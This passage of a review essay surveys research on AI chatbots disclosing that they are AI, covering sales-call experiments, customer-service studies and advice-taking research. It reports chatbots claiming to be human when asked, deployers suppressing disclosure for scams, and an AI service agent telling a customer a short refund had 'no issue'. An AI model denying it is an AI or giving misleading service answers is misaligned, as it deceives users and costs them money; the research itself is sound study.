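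If 31% of people ask directly, and the chatbot discloses to 92% of them, about 29 in every 100 people are told they are talking to an AI. With the worst text model, which discloses to 8% of those who ask, two or three are told. These figures are too low in one respect, because indirect questions will sometimes reveal an AI as well. But they are also too high, because nobody tells people to investigate in real conversations.

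The gaps are also widest where deception does most harm. People asked directly whether they were talking to an AI less often in scam, dating and social media scenarios than in customer service. In dating, this may be because the question would offend a real person. The models also disclosed less often when their role was to deceive.

Gausen and colleagues reply that disclosure on request still has some deterrent value, because a scammer must either risk being asked or work to suppress the answer. Their own results suggest that suppressing it takes little effort with the models they tested. The argument would be stronger if model makers trained in a disclosure that deployers could not switch off, though scammers could still retrain an open-weight model. Public campaigns could also encourage more people to ask. The researchers considered a universal "safe phrase" that would always produce a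 disclosure, but rejected it because inexperienced users might not know it, people who speak other languages would get less protection, and attackers would know which phrase to train out.

More asking would also make the remaining false answers more harmful. Let *h* again be the chance, in the user's mind, that the partner is human, and let *f* be the chance that an AI in that setting claims to be human when asked. If real people always say that they are human, then someone who hears "I'm human" should raise *h* to

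h / (h + (1 − h)·f)

Suppose the user starts out 50% sure that they are talking to a human. If AIs nearly always lie, with *f* at 90%, a claim to be human raises *h* only to 53%, so it is almost useless and a sensible user ignores it. If AIs rarely lie, with *f* at 10%, the claim raises *h* to 91%. A dishonest chatbot therefore becomes more convincing as other chatbots become more honest, much as an unlabelled bot does when companies label the others.

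## Sales calls: how much disclosure costs and why

People can take in a truthful notice without changing what they do. Sales calls are a good way to test this because a company can randomly choose who hears the notice and then count who buys. Two teams have done this with thousands of real customers, one offering loan renewals and the other offering freight to truck drivers. Disclosure eliminated most of the lender's sales. It reduced responses to the freight company by about an eighth, but did not detectably reduce the number of drivers who wanted the load.

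### Loan renewals

Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial services company to six kinds of sales call. Proficient workers called one group, inexperienced workers called another, and a voice chatbot called the other four. According to INFORMS's *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Sales by Four Times* (2019), a press release from the journal's publisher, the bot disclosed that it was a bot at the start, after the conversation, after the customer had bought, or never. All the calls followed a tight script. Sisodiya (2025), in *Data analysis of AI chatbot disclosure Dataset*, a student's reanalysis of the data, describes the offer as a promotional renewal that lasted 24 hours.

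Undisclosed bots sold as well as proficient workers and four times as well as inexperienced ones. A one-sentence disclosure before the conversation cut the purchase rate by more than 79.7% in relative terms. For every 100 sales by undisclosed bots, inexperienced workers made about 25 and bots that disclosed at the start made about 20.

Purchases fell less when disclosure came later. By Sisodiya's account, customers told after the conversation but before deciding and customers told after buying both bought significantly more often than those told at the start. A notice after the purchase cannot change the decision, but customers told before deciding knew they had spoken to an AI when they made their choice, just as those told at the start did. Part of the drop in purchases from early disclosure therefore seems to come from its effect on the conversation, and not from customers weighing the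 caller's identity against the offer. Late disclosure may also work partly by trapping people who find it harder to back out after a friendly talk.

Customers who had used AI before also reacted less strongly to the disclosure. Many more people have used AI now than in 2019, so a lender would probably lose fewer sales from the same notice today.

### Truck loads

Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, ran a similar experiment with 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. A voice chatbot called each driver, named a route and asked whether the driver could take a load, and a person would discuss the price later.

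One group of drivers heard a plain voice and no disclosure. A second group heard the bot introduce itself at the start as the company's "AI customer service". Three more groups heard an undisclosed bot that the researchers had made sound more human by adding interjections such as "well" and "mm-hmm", filler words such as "that, uh", or both. The last group heard both, plus the disclosure.

The table converts the linear estimates in Xu, Dai and Yan's *Online Appendix* into percentages for a driver with the model's baseline characteristics. "Interested" means the driver indicated willingness to take the load.

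| Voice | Disclosed? | Responded | Interested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | No | 85% | 35% |
| Plain | Yes | 74% | 36% |
| Interjections | No | 91% | 46% |
| Filler words | No | 92% | 55% |
| Interjections and filler words | No | 92% | 49% |
| Interjections and filler words | Yes | 87% | 50% |

Xu and colleagues report that disclosure reduces responses by about 11%. The table shows that this is a fall of 11 percentage points, from 85% to 74%, or about 13% in relative terms.

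The disclosure penalty that the paper is known for does not show up in drivers' interest in the load. With disclosure, 11 fewer drivers in every hundred responded to the bot, but about as many wanted the load. The estimated change in interest among all drivers is a rise of 0.8 points, with a margin of error from a fall of about 2.4 points to a rise of about 4. Among drivers who responded, interest was 7.5 points higher with disclosure than without. The simplest explanation is that most of the drivers who didn't respond because of the disclosure would have said no anyway, though some of those who did respond may have become more interested.

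Several differences could explain why the lender lost so much more. Drivers who expressed interest had only agreed to discuss price, while customers who renewed a loan had taken on debt. Drivers also routinely get calls about loads, and those who had heard from the bot before may have already suspected it was an AI, so they would have learned little from the notice.

Both bots followed scripts, and both experiments were over by the end of 2022, so neither is a good guide to the size of the penalty for a current voice agent. Newer evidence comes from written chat. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested a sales agent on 100 websites from May to September 2026. The agent greeted visitors with "I'm an AI shopping assistant". On the 20 sites that also had human chat staff, 11.26% of the visitors who engaged with the AI bought, booked or became a sales lead, compared with 11.20% of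 those who engaged with a person.

Tannenbaum works for the company that makes the agent. Every version of the AI disclosed that it was an AI, so the trial cannot measure the effect of disclosure. The comparison also covers only visitors who chose to chat, so it leaves out anyone who saw that the assistant was an AI and ignored it, just as a comparison limited to the drivers who responded would leave out those who hung up. Still, the disclosed AI matched human staff, which is hard to reconcile with a general rule that disclosure cuts sales by four fifths.

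### Hesitant voices and the duty to disclose

*Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* reports headline gains from more human voices of over 5.6% for response, 24.9% for conversation length and 10.1% for interest in the load. The response and interest figures are again percentage points, and they match the smallest gains in the appendix, which came from interjections alone. Filler words raised interest more, by almost 20 points.

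UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* (2023), an article from Xu's university, concludes that companies can be honest about their bots and still perform well, because the benefit was similar with or without disclosure. This holds for interest in the load, which was 49% without disclosure and 50% with it, but it is too generous for response rates. Disclosure lowered the humanised bot's response rate by 5.5 percentage points, half the drop for the plain bot. The humanised bot's response rate was then not significantly higher than that of an undisclosed plain bot.

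A company that has to disclose can make up the loss with a more natural voice. YunYou adopted the humanised voice after the experiment. Among 572 drivers it called both before and after the change, response rose by 6.8 points and interest by 12.4. There was no comparison group, so a busier season could explain some of the rise.

The result fits poorly with the idea that disclosure calibrates trust. Xu and colleagues suggest that the humanised voices worked by raising trust, and their evidence is that drivers who heard filler words were 10.6 points more likely to share information with the bot. But filler words such as "uh" are no evidence of a good load. Among drivers who had been told they were talking to an AI, the humanised voices raised interest by about 14 points, though the loads were no better. Whatever those drivers understood by "AI customer service", the disclosure did not stop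 an irrelevant feature of the voice from changing their answers.

Hesitations in the AI's speech can also undermine the disclosure. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of recorded scam calls, people often mistook AI clips with hesitations and breathing sounds for human ones. A driver who misses the opening sentence because of engine noise then hears only signs that the caller is a person. In the sample transcripts, the bot discloses that it is an AI, then immediately introduces itself again as "the dispatcher", a job drivers would normally expect a person to do. A listener could easily finish the call believing the caller was human, even though the company had disclosed.

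A duty to say "I am an AI" therefore regulates one sentence and leaves the rest of the call to the company. That sentence has some effect, as the 5.5 points show. But if the purpose is to help drivers judge what they hear, regulators would also need to consider sighs, pauses and job titles.

### Why people turn the bot down

Luo and colleagues found that customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt, and bought less because they saw it as less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo told Fox School of Business (2020) that such customers had no problem being rude. According to Sisodiya, the researchers surveyed customers after the calls and analysed the recordings, and found that undisclosed bots showed about as much knowledge and empathy as proficient workers. The customers' low opinion therefore came from the disclosure rather than from what the bot said.

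One weakness of the survey evidence is that researchers asked for opinions after the call. A customer who has just cut off a caller has a reason to rate that caller poorly, so low ratings could partly result from refusing.

Some people hang up before they can judge the call. Disclosure substantially shortened the loan calls and made drivers more likely to hang up. Someone who leaves in the first few seconds has not heard the offer, so they are reacting to bots in general and cannot be calibrating their trust to this particular call. Hanging up may still be a sensible policy if most automated sales calls are worthless. Hang-ups cannot fully explain the lender's lost sales, because Luo and colleagues report that disclosure still reduced sales after they accounted for hang-ups.

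Another explanation is legitimacy, the sense that someone is doing things properly. Across 13 experiments, Schilke and Reimann's *The transparency dilemma* (2025) found that people trust someone less after that person discloses using AI. The experiments had over 5,000 participants, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The loss of trust persisted when the researchers reworded the disclosure, when people already knew about the AI, and whether the disclosure was voluntary or mandatory.

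These experiments were about people who use AI in their own work, such as a manager who shortlists job candidates with ChatGPT, and nobody in them was talking to a bot. Schilke and Reimann's follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), breaks the problem into three doubts: using AI seems an unusual way to do the job, it suggests that the person is not committed to the work, and it makes the result seem less authentically theirs.

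The doubt about commitment probably carries over best to sales calls, though there customers would doubt the company's commitment. A customer may think that a lender that can't spare a person for five minutes won't be much help if a repayment goes wrong. This would explain why customers respond coldly to a competent bot, and making the bot more knowledgeable wouldn't fix it. The doubt about typicality should fade as automated calls become normal, but Schilke and Reimann consider it unclear whether the penalty will fade.

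Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, registered an experiment that bears on the legitimacy explanation. An AI voice agent was to call 8,000 customers of a large technology company to book appointments. Half would hear an extra sentence explaining why an AI was calling, for instance that it could offer an earlier appointment. If customers mainly doubt the bot's abilities, this should help little, but if they resent the company for using one, a good reason might keep them on the line. The November 2025 registration gives no results. The plan assigns all customers due on a given day to the same group, so a few unusual days could distort the comparison.

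*Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* describes a positive effect of disclosing that ChatGPT helped write advertisements, so disclosure does not always hurt the seller. Perhaps people accept AI help with writing but not calls from an AI, though the difference may also be that reading an ad takes much less time than a call.

### Being told and finding out

The sales figures don't cover what happens when people discover on their own that they were talking to a bot. A lender that considered only those figures would say nothing about the bot, or disclose it after the sale.

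In *The Disclosure Dilemma*, Long, Oyewole and colleagues tested this with 1,500 American adults in December 2024. Participants saw four social media posts on health from the US Centers for Disease Control (CDC). Some saw a badge and a caption saying that AI had generated or edited the post. Others saw no mention of AI, or an explicit denial. Another group saw posts with no mention of AI and then read that, according to news reports, the CDC had been using AI for such posts and had decided not to disclose it.

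An early AI label lowered ratings of the CDC's trustworthiness by 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. Ratings were half a point lower when people learned about the concealment afterwards than when they saw an early label. In the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI work makes people trust you less*, Schilke and Reimann likewise report that being exposed for using AI damages trust more than admitting it.

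These findings do not contradict the benefit of late disclosure on the loan calls, because the late notices were different. The lender's bot volunteered that it was an AI, and the researchers counted sales. In the study by Long and colleagues, the CDC was caught using AI, and participants rated their trust in it. The researchers also told them that the CDC had chosen to hide its use of AI, so the half-point difference reflects anger at concealment as well as any effect of timing. These participants read posts and did not talk to anyone.

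Companies that disclose their bots lose sales immediately, while those that conceal them are harmed only if customers find out, which most may never do. This gives companies a reason to conceal their bots, which is one argument for making disclosure compulsory.

The CDC experiment is also useful because the quality of the messages was known. They were real CDC posts, and as far as the researchers knew, no AI had written them. The early label still made them less credible, and participants who saw it answered fewer questions about the content correctly. Long and colleagues overstate this drop when they describe it as knowing 17% less. Their statistical model implies that the odds of a correct answer fell by 17%, which is only about three percentage points, since participants got about 79% of the questions right on average. Even this small loss had no offsetting gain, because the posts contained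 no errors for a warier reader to catch.

### What a lost sale shows

The quality of the offer on the loan calls is unknown. Luo and colleagues attribute the penalty to a bias against machines "despite the objective competence of AI chatbots". If so, customers had no good reason to become less willing to rely on the bot, and disclosure made their trust worse calibrated.

There is a reasonable case for this view, since the script and the loan were the same whether or not the bot disclosed what it was. Someone who would accept the offer from an apparent human but refuse it from a bot is making a mistake in one of those cases, unless the caller's identity affects the loan's value. These were also renewals, so the customers had already dealt with the company and should have needed less guidance from the caller than new borrowers would. Luo adds, in the INFORMS release, that bots benefit consumers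 because companies can pass on wage savings as lower prices.

But the inconsistency does not show which decision was the mistake. Proficient workers sold four times as many renewals as inexperienced ones. Their skill did not make the loans four times better, so much of the difference in purchase rates comes from skill at selling. That doesn't mean the inexperienced workers' customers were biased against novices and should have bought more. Similarly, when an undisclosed bot sells as well as a proficient worker, this shows that it is good at persuading people to renew, but not that they should.

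Customers may also have good reason to consider whether the caller is a bot. A scripted bot may be unable to answer an awkward question about fees. Bot calls cost almost nothing, so a company can call everyone, including people for whom the loan is a poor fit. An offer that expires in 24 hours also puts pressure on customers, and learning that the caller is a machine may be a useful prompt to slow down.

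The fall in sales is so large that, unless the lender's product was bad for the large majority of buyers, some of the customers who refused would have been better off accepting. Suppose that undisclosed bots sell 100 renewals and disclosed bots sell 20 of the same kind. All 80 lost sales can have been bad for the buyer only if at least 80 of the original 100 were bad. If 60 were good and 40 were bad, disclosure must have prevented at least 40 good sales, however well customers judged the offer.

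Customers as a whole could still have gained. Suppose they refused good and bad loans at the same rate, so that the 80 lost sales consist of 48 good loans and 32 bad ones. Suppose also that a good loan is worth $100 to the borrower. If a bad loan costs the borrower $300, customers lose $4,800 in benefits and avoid $9,600 in harm, a net gain of $4,800. If a bad loan costs only $100, customers lose a net $1,600. The value of refusing depends on the product, as it does with wariness towards advice.

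The main findings of Luo and colleagues do not show whether disclosure led customers to refuse bad loans more often than good ones, so the experiment does not test whether the change in behaviour reflects better calibrated trust.

In its freight calls, YunYou usually offers one load to about ten drivers, to be sure of finding someone. Between three and four of the ten would be interested if called by a plain undisclosed voice, and between five and six if that voice used filler words. The extra interest helps the platform, which needs only one driver, but it isn't clear that it helps the drivers, because more of them may spend time pursuing a load that only one can carry.

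Better studies would track customers after the call. Tannenbaum's trial does this in part, by subtracting refunds and cancellations from revenue and checking complaints. But refund data miss customers who wrongly refused a good offer. Researchers would have to randomise disclosure and then compare everyone they called, including those who refused, on what they paid in interest and fees, whether they missed repayments, and whether they borrowed elsewhere on worse terms.

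A quicker design would vary the offer as well as the notice, giving half the customers a good deal and half a poor one, with and without disclosure. Suppose 20% of customers accept each deal from an undisclosed bot. If disclosure cuts both rates to 4%, it has only made people warier. If it cuts the rate to 4% for the poor deal and 16% for the good one, it has helped them tell good deals from poor ones. Selling people deliberately poor loans would be unethical, but a laboratory study could run the same test with small sums.

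*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) uses a measure that would suit a laboratory test of disclosure. Participants picked a product, sometimes after talking to a chatbot that promoted sponsored items, and then chose between keeping the product and taking cash. They could change their minds after the researchers revealed which products were sponsored. Someone who then takes the cash has shown that they consider the purchase a mistake. Telling a random half of participants that they are talking to an AI would show whether disclosure reduces purchases people later regret by more than purchases they stand by. Regret is an imperfect test for a loan, whose costs may take a year to appear, but it reflects the buyer's interest better than a sales figure does.

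## Customer service: satisfaction, failures and human backup

Disclosing that an agent is an AI should put off fewer people in customer service than on the loan calls, where it prevented about four fifths of sales. People who get an unrequested sales call lose nothing by hanging up, but people who contact customer service still have their problem if they leave. Experiments mostly support this prediction, though the effect seems to depend on what is at stake and whether the chatbot solves the problem.

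### A refund for a cold pizza

In *Understanding users' responses to disclosed vs. undisclosed customer service chatbots* (2024), van der Goot, Koubayová and van Reijmersdal built a chatbot called Sara for an invented food delivery company. Participants complained that they had received the wrong pizza, late and cold, and Sara offered a full refund. One version introduced itself as "Sara from Yummy to Eat" and the other as "Sara, a chatbot from Yummy to Eat".

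The researchers first interviewed eight people in their mid-twenties, who tried the undisclosed version and then the disclosed one. Seven were already fairly sure that the undisclosed Sara was not human, because it replied too fast, made no typing errors and asked for details they had already given. Not everyone noticed the word "chatbot" in the second version. Those who did were glad to know, and one said it saved the effort of being polite. A few found the apologies less sincere, but they cared much more about the refund.

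In the experiment that followed, 194 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, each used one version. Disclosure had no significant effect on how human Sara seemed or on social presence, the feeling of dealing with another social being. The researchers did not measure satisfaction or trust.

A study of this size can miss a modest effect. With 94 people in one group and 100 in the other, the smallest difference it had an 80% chance of detecting, in standard deviations, was about

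2.8 × √(1/94 + 1/100) = 0.40

That is 0.4 points on the seven-point scale for social presence. The experiment would probably have missed a drop as small as the 0.18 points that followed the AI label on the CDC's posts. Social presence scored 5.79 without disclosure and 5.83 with it. The margin of error on that difference runs from a fall of about 0.24 points to a rise of about 0.32, so the experiment rules out a large loss of social presence but not a small one.

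The disclosure was also easy to miss. Afterwards, 24% of the people shown it picked out the introduction containing the word "chatbot", while 55% picked the one without it. In this group, 14% thought they had talked to a human, compared with 27% of those not shown the word. This difference was not significant in the researchers' test, which treated "I do not know" as a third answer (p = 0.072). A simpler comparison of "human" with all other answers gives a p-value of about 0.03, so the word probably did correct some people. The formula for a label's effect assumes that everyone reads and believes the label. Here the share of mistaken users fell by only about half, so the effect on reliance would be about half as large as the formula gives.

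Van der Goot and colleagues conclude that companies can safely tell customers they are talking to an AI, because customers care more about getting help in a friendly tone. The interviews support this, but the experiment did not vary the help or the tone. Every participant got a full refund, so they had little reason to resent dealing with an AI.

### When the chatbot fails

*Trust me, I'm a bot* (Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt, 2021) varied the stakes and the outcome. Participants read screenshots of a chat in which a customer who was moving home asked an energy company to transfer an electricity contract. The agent was called Leon, and half the participants learned at the end that it was a chatbot.

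In the first experiment, with 201 people, Leon always succeeded. Disclosure lowered trust in Leon from 6.56 to 6.10 on a seven-point scale among participants who had read that the customer would pay a much higher rate if the transfer failed. It made no significant difference among the others (6.33 and 6.26). In the second experiment, with 197 people and the lower stakes, Leon sometimes failed. Disclosure raised trust from 3.55 to 4.06 when Leon failed and made almost no difference when Leon succeeded (6.28 and 6.27).

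These results are less firm than they look. A drop in one group but not the other does not prove that the groups differ, and the direct tests of that difference were not significant in either experiment (p = 0.085 for the stakes and 0.104 for failure). Participants who did not receive the disclosure also tended to think that Leon was a chatbot, so the disclosure gave many participants little new information.

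The researchers explain the second result by attribution, the way people decide what caused an event. Someone who thinks Leon is an employee may conclude that he failed to transfer a contract because he was careless or unwilling. Learning that Leon is a chatbot gives them an explanation that involves no ill will. Mozafari told the University of Göttingen that people forgive a chatbot's mistake more readily than a human's.

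The detailed ratings fit this account. After a failure, disclosure raised ratings of Leon's honesty and goodwill by about 0.8 points each but hardly changed ratings of its competence (3.13 and 3.12).

Competence matters most for calibration, because it bears on whether to rely on the next answer. Disclosure did not change the competence rating when Leon failed. When Leon succeeded at the important task, disclosure lowered the rating from 6.75 to 6.16, even though the chat was the same and the contract had gone through. Nothing in the chat suggested that a chatbot would be less likely than an employee to succeed again, though a customer might reasonably suspect it.

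Mozafari and colleagues advise companies to send an automatic message revealing the chatbot's identity when it cannot solve a problem, as an inexpensive form of apology. A company that must disclose at the start cannot use this tactic. The experiments also do not show whether customers who knew from the start would be as forgiving. The disclosure may work partly because it comes just when people are looking for an explanation.

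Customers may forgive an AI's error but still reject its sympathy. *When customers know it's AI* (2025) compared replies from humans and language models after a service failure, and found that people saw simulated empathy as inauthentic. Those who knew generative AI better were more critical, whereas experience with AI had softened customers' reaction on the loan calls. Perhaps experience makes people more comfortable buying from an AI but less willing to accept sympathy from one.

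Concealment can lower satisfaction too. In *Chatbots in Disguise*, the group that did not learn it was talking to a chatbot gave the lowest satisfaction ratings. Its members also expressed stronger negative feelings in writing than they reported, which the researchers describe as strategic behaviour. Customers may exaggerate their anger to get a better offer when they think a person might be reading.

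### Chatbots with hidden employees

Many companies use both a chatbot and employees to answer customers in the same chat window. The chatbot answers what it can and an employee handles the rest, often without the customer knowing. A message that says "I am a chatbot" is therefore only partly true.

*More Than a Bot* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when a company also tells customers that humans are involved. The researchers worked with a multinational telecommunications company whose agent introduced itself to everyone as "Lisa, an automated chatbot". When the software was less than 95% confident that it had understood a message, an employee approved, edited or replaced its suggested answer. Employees stepped in during 61% of chats.

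Over two weeks in February 2019, the researchers randomly assigned 8,966 customers to four groups. One group read at the start that a human colleague would answer if Lisa could not. Another read this only when an employee stepped in. A third saw both notices, and the fourth saw neither.

| Notice about employees | Words per customer message | Employee replies per chat | Employee time per chat |
|---|---|---|---|
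| None | 7.1 | 0.74 | 38 seconds |
| At the start | 8.8 | 1.03 | 53 seconds |
| When an employee stepped in | 7.2 | 1.02 | 54 seconds |
| Both | 8.9 | 1.26 | 63 seconds |

Customers who learned about the employees at the start wrote longer messages in fuller sentences. The researchers argue that the chatbot handled these messages less well than a few keywords, so it passed more of them to employees. They estimate that disclosure raised the cost of human involvement by 38–70%. They also scored by hand how far each chat had solved the customer's problem and found no difference between the groups.

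Message style cannot be the whole explanation, though. The notice given when an employee stepped in hardly changed the length of messages, yet it raised the number of employee replies as much as the notice at the start did. Customers who know that a person has joined may keep the conversation going.

In a second experiment, 288 people asked an invented phone company about an unexpectedly high bill. No employee took part, but the researchers pretended that one did by delaying a reply for 50 seconds. Participants who read about human colleagues again wrote more fully, and were more concerned about making a good impression. Most participants said they would want to know about human involvement, and some said they would feel fooled if they found out later.

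On the telecommunications website, customers who read about the employees at the start wrote slightly more negative messages and asked for an employee more often, though such requests appeared in only 3.3% of all chats. A company might have hoped that mentioning its staff would reassure people. Gnewuch and colleagues cite an experiment by Castelo and colleagues in which customers rated a service lower after learning that they had dealt with a chatbot, because they thought the company was cutting costs.

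Today's language models handle full sentences well, so customers' politeness probably causes companies fewer problems than it did in 2019. The experiment is still useful evidence about customers, who changed how they wrote when they learned who might be reading. This is a social response and need not involve any judgement about whether the answers were right.

### Language-model agents in the field

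*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) reports an August 2024 trial in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. A language-model agent handled routine chats for 302 service workers, who watched and could take over, while 345 others worked without it. Among chats that the agent was eligible to handle, those in the group with the agent were about 13% shorter, but customers rated them 0.42 points lower on a five-point scale. The share of customers who had to try again rose by 2.5 percentage points.

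The trial compared an AI agent with human workers, but did not test the effect of telling customers they were talking to an AI. The lower ratings could therefore reflect worse help, dislike of machines or both, though the repeat contacts suggest that at least some of the help was worse. Only about 17% of customers rated their chats. Agents have also improved a lot since 2024.

A human took over in 7,541 of the 11,507 eligible chats in the first group, or 66%. Software that watched for requests beyond the agent's abilities triggered most of these transfers. The share of customers who ask for a person, such as the 3.3% on the telecommunications website, can therefore greatly understate how many need one.

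Industry figures are more favourable to disclosed AI, but they are weaker evidence. *Why Transparency is a Good AI CX Strategy*, published by Execs In The Know, an association of customer service managers, reports that most customers stay when a company discloses its AI at the start and offers a human. In some deployments, AI satisfied the customer in 93% of the conversations it handled, and human agents in 98%. These are companies' own figures, and like Tannenbaum's, they exclude customers who avoided the AI.

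Offering a human agent may matter as much as disclosing the AI. Customer Experience Dive's *A clear path to a live agent grows trust in AI customer service* (2026) reports a survey by Five9, which sells customer service software, in which four in five consumers said they would use AI service if they could clearly reach a person. This option could help calibration in a way that a label alone cannot, because customers who doubt an answer can ask a person, though it only helps if they doubt the answers that are wrong.

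### Satisfied with a wrong answer

Customers' satisfaction depends partly on how the service compares with what they expected. Gnewuch and colleagues describe an experiment by Grimes and colleagues in which disclosure lowered people's expectations of how well a chatbot would converse, which made it easier for the chatbot to exceed them. Customers could then be more satisfied with the same chat, even though it helped them no better. Satisfaction also depends on what customers believe about the outcome, which may be wrong.

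A transcript in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* shows how this can happen. A customer who had paid 653 for a product was refunded 598 and asked why. The AI agent apologised, looked at a screenshot of the refund and replied that the refund had gone through with no issue. This was true of the refund order it had checked, but the reply did not answer the customer's question. When the customer persisted, a human worker took over and found that the refund request had left out a service fee. The worker refunded the remaining 55, and the customer thanked them warmly.

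If the customer had instead believed the AI, as an Air Canada passenger once believed the airline's chatbot about a refund, they would have left satisfied but lost 55. The company would have recorded a short chat with no transfer to a human, and perhaps a good rating.

In a hypothetical example, 100 customers each ask an AI whether their refund is complete. It tells all of them that there is no issue, but 20 are each owed another 55. Customers who accept the answer rate the service 5 out of 5. Those who question it reach a human who always finds any missing money, but they rate the service 3 because of the trouble.

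| How customers respond | Queries | Average rating | Money never recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept 90% of answers at random | 10 | 4.8 | 990 |
| Accept 70% of answers at random | 30 | 4.4 | 770 |
| Query only the wrong answers | 20 | 4.6 | 0 |

If a label moves customers from the first row to the second, satisfaction falls, four more people recover their money, and 16 others query a correct answer. The change is worthwhile only if each of the 20 extra queries costs less than 11 in customers' and employees' time. The best-calibrated customers, in the third row, are less satisfied than the most trusting ones and more satisfied than the wary ones, so a company can't tell from its average rating how well customers' reliance matches the quality of the answers.

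Customers reach the third row only if they notice that 598 is less than 653. The customer in the transcript knew what the product had cost, and could have used that knowledge to catch an employee's mistake just as well. Showing the amount paid next to the amount refunded in the chat would help more people make the comparison than telling them that the agent is an AI.

Hand-scoring transcripts, as Gnewuch and colleagues did, would not reliably catch these errors either, because a problem can look solved when the customer has accepted a wrong answer. Researchers would have to check a sample of answers against the company's account records.

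## Following advice: when the word "AI" raises reliance and when it lowers it

Customers' ratings of a chat don't show how much they relied on the answer, but researchers who study advice can measure reliance more directly by asking people for an answer before and after they receive the advice. Their experiments test the third step in the argument for disclosure, that knowing about the AI changes what people do. It often does, but the direction varies. Given the same advice, people told that it comes from an algorithm or an AI follow it more in some experiments and are less willing to follow it in others.

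### Weight on advice

Researchers call this before-and-after design the judge-advisor method. If the answers are numbers, they can calculate the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

Someone who guesses that a man weighs 183 pounds, receives advice of 163 and settles on 174 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds towards the advice. Their weight on advice is 0.45, on a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely).

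Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, used this method to isolate the effect of the source. They asked 202 people to guess someone's weight from a photograph, then gave them all the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the true weight. The advice was the average guess of 415 earlier participants, so the researchers could truthfully tell one group that it came from other people and another that an algorithm had calculated it. The table shows the result, along with those of three similar experiments.

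| Question | Human source | Weight on human advice | Weight on algorithm's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of a person in a photo | Average of earlier participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Next week's chart position of a song | Average of 275 people | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| How much one stranger would like another | Average of 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Weight of a person in a photo | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

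Logg and colleagues call this preference algorithm appreciation. When 119 other researchers saw the materials for the dating question, they predicted the opposite, that people would put 14 points more weight on the human advice.

The extra reliance helped in the photo task because the advice was almost perfect, but participants could not have known that. In another experiment, participants estimated the chance that a North American or EU country would impose sanctions over a cyber attack before the end of 2016. The advice was 12%, but the event happened on 29 December. Someone who started at 40% and gave the advice a weight of 0.30 would have ended at 32%. With a weight of 0.45, they would have ended at 27%, further from the truth.

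Logg and colleagues also tested a case in which the two sources really did differ in quality. They told some participants that the advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that it came from an algorithm based on 314 people's estimates. Suppose that people's errors are independent and cancel out on average, and let σ² be the average squared error of one person's guess. Someone who puts weight *w* on the average of *n* other guesses then has an expected squared error of

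(1 − w)²·σ² + w²·σ²/n

When the advice is one stranger's guess, the best weight is 0.5, which halves the squared error. Participants gave it 0.24, which leaves 64% of the error. When the advice is an algorithm's combination of 314 guesses, the best weight is almost 1, which removes more than 99% of the squared error. Participants gave it 0.34, which leaves 44%. They were right to rely more on the algorithm than on the stranger, but they raised the weight by only 0.10 when the difference in quality justified about 0.50, so they made worse use of the better source. Real guesses share some biases, so the possible gain is smaller than the formula suggests.

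### After people see mistakes

An older finding seems to contradict this one. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people to play admissions officers at a business school and predict how well real students had done. Participants also learned that the school had a statistical model for making these predictions. Some first saw the model's forecasts for 15 students alongside the true results. Others made their own forecasts and then saw the true results, some did both, and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether to base their bonus on their own forecasts or the model's for ten more students.

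People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it, although it was more accurate than they were. This also happened when participants chose between the model and another person, and in a task about airline traffic where people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Across the five studies, 83% of those who saw both the model and the human perform saw the model do better. Even these people chose the model less often than those who had not seen it perform, and the difference was significant in three of the four studies that allowed the comparison.

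Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because the researchers had described it as sophisticated and its forecasts were then off by about 23 percentiles on average. But participants' own forecasts were off by about 27, and seeing those errors did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

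Logg and colleagues argue that the two findings are compatible. Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' studies who had seen no results either preferred the model or had no preference, and Logg and colleagues' participants had also not seen the algorithm's record. *Algorithm Aversion* is about how people respond after seeing an algorithm make mistakes, though other researchers had cited it as evidence that people generally distrust algorithms.

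Reliance also depends on whether people have to give up their own judgement and on their expertise. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 88% chose an algorithm's estimate over another participant's, but only 66% chose it over their own. Seventy US national security professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, while 301 online workers gave more weight to the algorithm's advice than to people's. Given the algorithm's advice, the online workers made more accurate forecasts than the professionals.

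Most people who read an AI label today have already used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. The label should remind them of those mistakes and lower their reliance if they react like the participants in *Algorithm Aversion*, but some evidence suggests that they don't. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) interviewed and observed 51 daily chatbot users in the United States, Germany and Singapore. Among users who felt that AI had made them more capable, even serious errors did little to change their habits. One woman's chatbot repeatedly promised to build an investor presentation, then failed ten hours before the meeting, but she kept using it because she felt it had helped her so much elsewhere in her life.

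Beacock and colleagues recruited only daily users, so their study left out anyone who had quit using chatbots after a bad mistake. People can also keep using a chatbot without believing a particular answer. A medical student in the study laughed off an invented figure in investment advice and said his trust could not be broken "because I never had it in the first place".

### Tasks that seem suited to a machine

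*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines many of these experiments to find out what determines the direction of the effect. According to the MIT Sloan School of Management, it covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Coders rated how capable AI seemed in each study's setting and how much the task called for personal treatment.

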